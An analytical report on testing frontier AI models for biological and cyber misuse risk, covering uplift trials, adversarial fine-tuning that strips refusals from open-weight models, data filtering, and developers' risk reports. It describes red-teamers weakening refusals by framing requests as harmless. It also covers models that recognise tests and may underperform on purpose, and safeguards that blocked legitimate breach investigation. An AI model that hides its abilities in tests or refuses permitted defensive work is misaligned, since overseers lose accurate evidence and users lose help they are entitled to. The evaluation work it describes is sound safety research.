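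Developers have since added tests that are closer to daily research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that older tests tend to miss because they were built from published figures. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three more exploratory tests. In the first, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet made public, so it can't have memorised the answers. In the second, it tries to develop new methods in computational biology. In the third, it carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

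### Experts in open-ended sessions

Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours red-teaming GPT-5.5, which means deliberately trying to get harmful help from it. The model usually discussed concepts but withheld practical details. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits the help a novice would get, but that an experienced person could still use the model to find bottlenecks in a project and choose a direction. Presenting a request as harmless sometimes weakened the model's refusals, though the team did not make a concerted attempt to break them.

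Sessions like these can reveal abilities that no question set covers. GPT-5.5, given a set of samples and a research aim, proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. SecureBio's experts said GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on work with possible harmful uses, although it still needed human judgement. Without OpenAI's filters, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information. But there was no comparison group, so "uplift" here is the experts' impression rather than a measured difference.

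After the limited release, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards on a separate set of prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models on that test refuse over 90%.

### Planning with and without a model

Measuring uplift requires comparing at least two groups of people, one of which works without the model. The cheapest method is to give the groups tasks they can do at a desk.

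*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices questions and coding tasks from several biology benchmarks. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with models, roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper's main result is given as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for a ratio of odds. On one DNA-design task, the average score was 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them, while on a long-form virology test the group without models did slightly better (0.582 against 0.534). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

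In other trials, participants write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects the public studies of this and related kinds, most of them by AI companies. In a study of 15 teams by the research organisation RAND, teams with a model scored 0.94 times as high as teams without one. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found a ratio of 1.15. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's ratios for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons ranged from 1.5 to 2.5. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, but a later study that included the same model gave 1.5. Several of the studies were published without the number of participants.

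These are also ratios of grades, not of the probability of success. A score of 50 out of 100 is 2.5 times a score of 20, but both plans may contain an error that would make the attack fail.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the benefit carries over to physical work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 participants did not have the models. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

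Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks resembling the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They tried to produce a virus that laboratories commonly use and that is not known to cause disease. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

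The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |

The models made no measurable difference to the main outcome, but they may have helped with parts of the work. The group with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so this estimate is also compatible with no benefit.

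Most forecasters had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was a 12% success rate with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

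The trial leaves out several obstacles that an attacker would face. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Participants did the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project, and some tasks, particularly assembling DNA, were simpler than in practice. But other features of the trial could make the models look less useful than they might be to a determined attacker. Participants could not study or use the models outside sessions, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. They were also paid volunteers with eight weeks, whereas someone with a strong motive might take a year.

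### What fifty people per group can show

Trials of this size are hard to interpret because few participants succeed. Suppose a developer gives 50 novices internet access and another 50 internet access and a model. If five succeed in the first group (10%) and nine in the second (18%), the gain is eight percentage points, and the model appears to have nearly doubled the success rate.

The standard error of the gain is

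√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 points. That gives a 95% margin of about 13.5 points, so the interval runs from −5.5 to +21.5 points. At the bottom end the model makes people slightly worse. At the top it more than triples their success rate, from 10% to over 30%. The same trial would let the developer write "no statistically significant uplift" and a critic write "success nearly doubled", and both would be correct.

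Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people. The developer would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 18%.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

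It was still informative about large effects. A 95% interval for the difference in the main outcome, calculated by a method suited to small counts, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. That excludes the 15-point gain the median forecaster expected, but not a rise from 6% to 12%, which would double the number of capable people.

### Do high scores show real-world risk?

Models beat the experts on question sets, but they made no measurable difference to the main outcome of the laboratory trial. Some people conclude that benchmark scores are weak evidence of danger. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Much laboratory skill is also learned by practice and hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video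 can show how a task is done.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation for the trial's result. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For the DNA-assembly task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which takes no manual skill. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, and only some of those were right. In their final attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method.

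That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may have been better at the rest of the work. Hands-on skill remained an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 still failed. But some of what looked like poor technique was the result of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. These models also handle badly written prompts better.

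Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. Among the trial's novices who worked without models, more than half grew cells, which gives this view some support, but only about one in fifteen completed all three core tasks, which counts against it.

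The objection is valid because a high score doesn't demonstrate uplift, but it offers weaker reassurance. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, while a developer in late 2026 has to decide about much stronger models and users who may have some training. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and helped with the trial, says that studying how much models help teams of experts will need new and harder trial designs.

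Even a clear laboratory result would not directly measure the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the trial's result. They then considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the other group. This fivefold uplift raised the median forecast to 0.7%, slightly more than double the original figure. The forecasters evidently thought a novice's lack of skill is only one of the things that prevent such outbreaks.

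### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A developer can rule danger out with evidence that its model does not give much help, or rule it in with evidence that the model does. A test that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

Question sets were once useful for ruling out danger. A model that could not answer a virologist's questions probably could not guide a novice through a virologist's work, provided the testers had tried hard enough to get correct answers from it. A high score never proved that a model was dangerous, because a person with perfect advice could still fail if they lacked skill, materials or persistence.

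Now that the leading models outscore the experts, low scores no longer occur. What a result should do to a developer's estimate of the danger follows from

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if dangerous) ÷ P(result if not dangerous)

If nearly every new model beats the experts, a new model is almost certain to beat them whether or not it would help anyone make a weapon, so the result barely changes the odds that it would. This happens well before a model answers every question correctly. GPT-5.5 got almost half of the virology test wrong, but its score was already too high to reassure anyone. SecureBio's harder question sets can still show which of two models knows more, but the experts' score no longer works as a threshold below which a new model would count as safe.

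Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the computer scientist David Krueger telling Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but not to be safe. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, since a weak model's poor scores are evidence of safety, but it fits the leading models well. Zhang also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and expected clear answers of this kind to become "difficult or impossible".

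A large enough trial can still rule out a particular amount of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which the developer first decides how large a gain would matter and claims safety only if the whole interval lies below that gain. In the example with 50 people per group, the interval reaches 21.5 points, so the developer could not rule out a 10-point gain. In Active Site's trial it reaches about 7 points, which rules out a 10-point gain but not a 5-point one.

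Ruling out a gain of five percentage points requires a large trial. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model and the model truly makes no difference, a trial would need about 530 people in each group to have a 95% chance of showing that the gain is below five points. That is seven times as many as Active Site had.

### Criteria set in advance

A developer that decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the test results can find a reason to release the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sets the criteria in advance. It specifies who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack a plan must cover, and how much the model must improve the plans for its help to count as "material".

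A model's help counts as material only if it improves at least one of the experts' grades by a tenth of that grade's scale or more, and the improvement is statistically significant. This must hold both for people who write a new plan with the model and for people who use it to revise a plan they wrote without it. Further criteria cover the quality of the model's instructions and the planned attack's chance of success. A model reaches the overall threshold only if it meets all of these criteria.

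Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model in a study of 527 non-experts, 139 of them assigned to biology. The biology group planned an attack by a lone person with $7,500, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model gave no material uplift in biology, although the experts rated 19% of its instruction there as equal to an expert's, well above the 10% criterion. It gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon's team then changed the model's training and content filter, tested again, and found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

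The criteria made the decision quick and hard to argue with afterwards, but they are better suited to showing that a model is dangerous than to showing that it is not. The study corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, which lowers the chance of a false alarm but raises the chance of missing a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues advise the opposite for safety studies, since a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. Requiring a difference of a tenth of the scale can also exclude large relative changes. If experts gave unassisted plans a 2% chance of causing mass casualties, a model could quadruple that to 8% and still fall short. Nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success are the experts' guesses.

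### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A developer could judge a new model faster still if it didn't need new participants. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores with a formula of the form

U ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

where U is the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. Each β expresses how much a higher score on one benchmark adds to uplift, and researchers would estimate it from earlier trials that measured both. A developer could then run the benchmarks on each new version and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set level.

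The evidence that Vaccaro and colleagues collected is not enough to fit this formula reliably. Their review contains nine uplift ratios for biological tasks, from studies that used different tasks, participants and grading. With several benchmarks in the formula, nine results would leave the βs almost undetermined. Developers most need predictions for models that score higher than any in the earlier trials, but the formula would be least reliable for those models. More trials that test several generations of models on the same tasks would help with both problems.

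### Trials that take longer than a release

Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Money is less of an obstacle than time, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. But a question set like this loses much of its value once models beat the experts, and adding another model to an existing trial is cheap.

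METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and using benchmarks between trials. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, at least in part. The developer of an open-weight model would have to wait for the trial before publishing the weights.

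## Testing without safeguards, and removing dangerous capability before release

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with other instructions, better tools or more tries. Luck and memorised answers can inflate a score. Leaving those aside, a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do:

best score the testers got ≤ best score anyone could get from the same model

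The developer of a hosted model can keep testing after release and restrict access if the model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities rises. People who download an open-weight model can look for better ways to bring out those capabilities for as long as they like. Before publishing weights, a developer can try as hard as a capable attacker would to bring them out, or try to build a model that lacks them.

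### What moves the lower bound

How testers set up a model can matter more than which model they test. Changing three settings raised GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score from 0.61 to 8.34 out of 16. Tools also matter, but more for some tasks than others. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. A web browser accounted for much of the improvement they achieved in biology. On hacking challenges, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

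The value of extra tries varies just as much. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A model with a one-in-ten chance on every challenge would reach 75% in 14 tries, because 1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.77. If the tries are independent, the estimate implies that gpt-oss had less than a 1% chance per try on more than a fifth of the challenges. Hundreds of tries are practical for someone searching downloaded source code for flaws, but on a live network they would probably expose the attacker. On two biology tests, having the model answer repeatedly and taking its most common answer did not help.

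### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Exercises often contain clues, such as an invented company or a target that holds nothing but a secret code. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A model trained to avoid harm might recognise a weapons test and refuse, or give a worse answer than it could, which is harder to detect because it looks the same in the results as a real lack of ability.

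Testers can remove the clues and see whether the score changes, or check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability already. This check can fail if the model never succeeds during training, because there is no success to reward.

Recognising a test does not always lower a model's score. The Claude models that entered real companies' systems in 2026 carried on after testers had told them the targets were simulated. Believing that a target is simulated is useful in a capability test if it makes the model try harder, but in a safeguard test it could make the model look more willing to cause harm than it would be in ordinary use.

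### Why refusals do not count for open weights

Developers can reasonably count a hosted model's refusals when estimating its risk, because the refusals are part of what they release. But once a model's weights are open, other people can train it to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues criticise developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm by how often the models refused unsafe requests, since this measures only the published version.

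Reporting only the score of a model that refuses to answer can mislead readers about what the model knows. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After adversarial fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

AISI therefore calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release. It also recommends giving auditors full access to the model, since an auditor who can only send it questions can't find out what it might do once modified.

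### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's study, published on 5 August 2025, was the first full account of adversarial fine-tuning as a test before release. The imagined attacker had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, since someone who could would have much less to gain from the release.

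Wallace and colleagues made three altered versions of the larger gpt-oss model. One no longer refused requests, one had further training to do as well as possible in biology, and one had further training in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of them.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Practice material | Biology questions, laboratory procedures containing errors, and web research | 264 hacking challenges |
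| Tools | Web browser | Command line and web browser |
| Main tests | Four sets of questions about laboratory work and biological threats | Professional-level challenges and five simulated networks, all kept out of training |
| Comparison models | OpenAI's o3 without refusals, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | The ordinary version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time |
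| Result | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three | No better than o3 on any test |

The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer and partly because it became more capable. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had created practice material to address that weakness. On four question sets from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

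The cyber training made almost no measurable difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on an approach that might have worked. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

### From the results to the release

Before releasing the weights, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the company's threshold for abilities that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not bring the model to that level. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to existing biological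 risk, and found that other open models already scored nearly as high on most tests.

The argument on the first question relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the altered gpt-oss generally scored no better than o3, so gpt-oss should be below High as well. The comparison was fairly cautious, because the altered gpt-oss had been trained for these tasks and o3 had not. But if OpenAI misjudged o3, the conclusion about gpt-oss could be wrong too. The safety margin in biology may also have been thin, since in July 2025 OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent, another of its products, as High in that field.

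OpenAI compared an adversarially fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with three open models that had not been fine-tuned this way. The other models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. A developer that instead tested its own model as published against adversarially fine-tuned versions of rival models could make a dangerous release look harmless.

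### What has happened since

Other developers were slow to adopt the method. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026) that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The developer of Inkling, another open-weight model, has since reported one. Casper and colleagues mention two toolkits for testing altered models but say that no standard procedure exists. Results depend on the training data and settings, and a defence that resists one kind of alteration can fail against another.

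DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026, but the document had disappeared from its website by the next day. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), under the policy DeepSeek would test every model it planned to release openly, with the protections of its online service switched off, for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Even if DeepSeek follows the policy, this test is weaker than OpenAI's, because switching off a service's filters can leave in place the refusals trained into the weights.

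### What a fine-tuning test misses

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the model's full ability. Their practice material was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used basic supporting software and did not try adding back the documents on weapons that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

An attacker might also exceed the assumed budget, and a state could easily do so. OpenAI's training methods were among the best available, which partly compensates for this, but only against attackers in 2025.

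Later techniques are a harder problem because they also work on weights published years earlier. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training on the same base model. So OpenAI's finding that cyber training added little to gpt-oss may not hold for other models or newer methods.

Attackers might also add specialised software to a model, use several open models together, or send the harmless-looking parts of a job to a stronger hosted model, and a developer can't test every combination. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a hosted model, but they list combining gpt-oss with other models among the methods that might have improved gpt-oss's scores.

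### Leaving out the knowledge

Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in the weights. Developers can instead remove documents on dangerous topics from the training data, so that the model never learns from them. Anthropic has used a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says that such knowledge is difficult to remove after training, and that current methods can have difficulty removing all of it without damaging the model's other abilities.

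The main experiment on open weights is Deep Ignorance, a joint project of AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed varying amounts of material on biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. AISI reports that filtering resisted this more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Outsiders can undo even the best defences added after training within several hundred training steps.

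Casper and colleagues discuss the limits of these results. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model with a web browser can look up such material itself, though it may search less well if it doesn't understand the subject. Thousands of fine-tuning steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting suitable training data. A 6.9-billion-weight model is also tiny by current standards, and larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses, or work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents.

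OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It had filtered the training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed from both, the models did about equally well in biology. One likely reason is that the same facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half the documents still learns most of the facts. The comparison is only weak evidence about removing the material altogether, which Deep Ignorance tried.

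Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other work that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, while filtering out a narrow topic does not. But a broader filter also removes more useful ability. The Deep Ignorance filter discarded many harmless documents, and a model that knows little about dangerous viruses will be less useful to people developing vaccines against them. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long and expensive training run that its filter didn't work.

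### Filtering out attack skills

In the autumn of 2026 three Chinese developers announced that they had applied filtering to hacking:

| Developer and model | Date | What the developer says it removed | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Cyber-related data, and cyber tasks used in later training | Open weights planned |
| Tencent, Hy4 | 4 November | Material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing | Open weights planned |
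| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Data meant to improve attack skills | Hosted only |

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard, so it allows a model as dangerous as any already available. Tencent limited Hy4's security training to defensive content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. Because Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only as a hosted model, it depends less on filtering than the other two companies do.

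In August, Z.ai had instead delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, Axios reported. The weights still had the hacking ability after the delay.

The evidence that filtering worked is still weak. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) reports that Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking or would make harmful biological experiments much easier. Comparing Hy4 with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, before and after adversarial fine-tuning on hacking, would provide stronger evidence.

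### Can filtering work for hacking?

Filtering will probably achieve less in cyber than in biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised facts, and a developer can remove many of the documents containing them without making the model worse at writing emails or software. An exploit writer mostly needs skills that any good programmer has, such as reading code closely, understanding how a computer uses memory, and testing one idea after another. A developer can't filter those out and still sell a coding assistant. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and give attack and defence in cybersecurity as an example of closely linked skills.

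The gpt-oss results support the doubts. The model mostly failed at hacking because of general weaknesses, which developers are working hard to fix for ordinary customers. As developers fix these weaknesses, models may get better at hacking even if nobody trains them to hack.

By contrast, GLM-5.3's later training improved its exploit writing far more than its ability to trigger known flaws. This suggests that writing exploits depends partly on specialised practice, so a developer that leaves out such practice may release a model that is noticeably less useful to attackers. However, an attacker could supply the practice later. A computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so hacking exercises are much easier to produce and grade than laboratory experiments. Leaving out the practice would then make attacks harder, mainly for people who lack the money or skill to train models,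 but would not prevent them.

Tencent and Alibaba also kept their models' ability to find flaws, which both say can help people fix them. But finding a flaw is the first step of many attacks. An attacker could use a filtered model to find a weakness, then write the exploit alone or with another model.

### What filtering costs

Filtering out attack skills appears to weaken models only slightly outside security. Tencent reports that in a blind comparison across 579 tasks, finance professionals gave Hy4 an average score of 3.04 and GLM-5.3 2.68. Results for programming are mixed. In scores reported by Stan, Qwen4-Max was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark (75.7 against 74.2) but well behind on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work (48.5 against 59.6). The models differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of the filter.

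Filtering probably harms defenders most. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems with permission, and analysts use reverse engineering to work out what malware does. Tencent filtered out material on both. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July breach because US models' safeguards interfered with the work. Wei (2026) argues in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer. Filtering would be at least as much of a problem in such a case, because a developer can lift a hosted model's refusals for a trusted customer but can't quickly add an ability the model never learned.

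A developer could reduce this drawback by releasing the filtered weights and hosting a separate copy, with the attack training added, for vetted security teams. If it trained that copy before publishing the weights, it would also learn how easily an attacker could restore the ability.

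## Published risk assessments and outside testers

A developer that has tested its model knows more about it than anyone else, and usually wants to sell it. Everyone outside the company has to rely on what the developer publishes and on the few external testers it gives access to the model.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | The developer | Tests of one model, with their results and limits | Anyone |
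| Risk report | The developer | An argument about how much risk the developer's models pose | Anyone, usually with some passages removed |
| Outside tester's report | The tester | The tester's findings and the terms of its access | Usually anyone |
| Report to a government | The developer or a government body | Details that are too sensitive to publish | Officials |

A risk report has to reach a conclusion, unlike a system card, and it can also cover models that the public will never use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

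Outside testers' findings may appear in the developer's system card or in their own report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies could have written it alone, because each lacks access to the others' systems.

### How Anthropic argues that a risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. It covers four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, and AI that speeds up AI research. The analysis of each threat follows roughly the same order, from a threat scenario to an overall assessment of the risk.

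For known weapons, the scenario is that a model gives substantial help to people who want to make, obtain or use one. Anthropic no longer argues that current models are too weak to do this. It acts as though they have crossed the threshold at which they can significantly assist such people, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. Its argument therefore depends on safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive, later monitoring of conversations, limits on access, and rewards for people who report ways around the protections. Anthropic concludes that there is a low risk of someone getting dangerous help despite these safeguards.

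The report also reveals that for eleven months Anthropic ran 133 million contractor conversations with its models without the biological filters. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company retroactively worsened its earlier rating for known weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its February report, so readers of that report had no way to discover it.

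Even a small gap of this kind can matter a great deal. Suppose filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, so 1% get through. If 5% of all requests bypass the filters, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6%, six times as much. This assumes that dangerous requests are equally common everywhere. They are probably rarer among contractors than among the public, which is a reason to accept Anthropic's rating. But a developer whose models are capable of causing harm has to show that its safeguards are actually running, as well as that they work in tests.

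Anthropic also rates the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, though with substantial uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that cyberattacks are not among the main threats in Anthropic's report, even though Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April because of its hacking ability. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first but now values them because Anthropic discloses alarming things in them that it did not have to.

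### How complete system cards are

A reader can judge a test result only with some basic facts about the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these facts into a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets and similar benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

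- which threat the test is relevant to, and which results would rule danger in or out
- how many questions there are, and how the testers graded the answers
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get the best out of it
- the scores, their margins of error and the number of runs
- how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- what the developer concludes, what would prove it wrong, and who disagreed

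Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so 23 is the usual maximum for one test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three system cards from spring 2025 against the standard. Analysts judged each criterion met, partly met or not met, settled their disagreements in meetings, and then asked the companies for objections.

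| System card | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the three cards, and eight of those were met fully, so developers could improve a lot just by copying each other. No card met the other seven criteria, even partly. Among other things, all three lacked a sample question, full details of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and a concrete statement of what result would overturn the developer's conclusion.

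Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its model card showed progress but not whether the model had reached an expert's level. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of one test.

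OpenAI's system card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio later required them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden a real improvement. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the card came out, but OpenAI could have explained how the format might affect the result.

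These scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and they exclude trials with human participants and expert red-teaming. All three cards predate the standard, and the developers may have improved since. But Reed and colleagues chose these cards for their detail, and some companies had published no card for their leading models.

### What developers leave out, and why

If a developer publishes which steps of making a weapon its model is good at, attackers learn where the model would be most useful to them. But without those details, readers can't check whether the test covers the hard steps or only the easy ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in their scoring.

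Other details are trade secrets, such as the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance. Leaving them out makes it hard to tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a poor test. A reader who saw only GLM-5.3's first, very low ExploitBench score from Japan could not have known that the test set-up was the cause.

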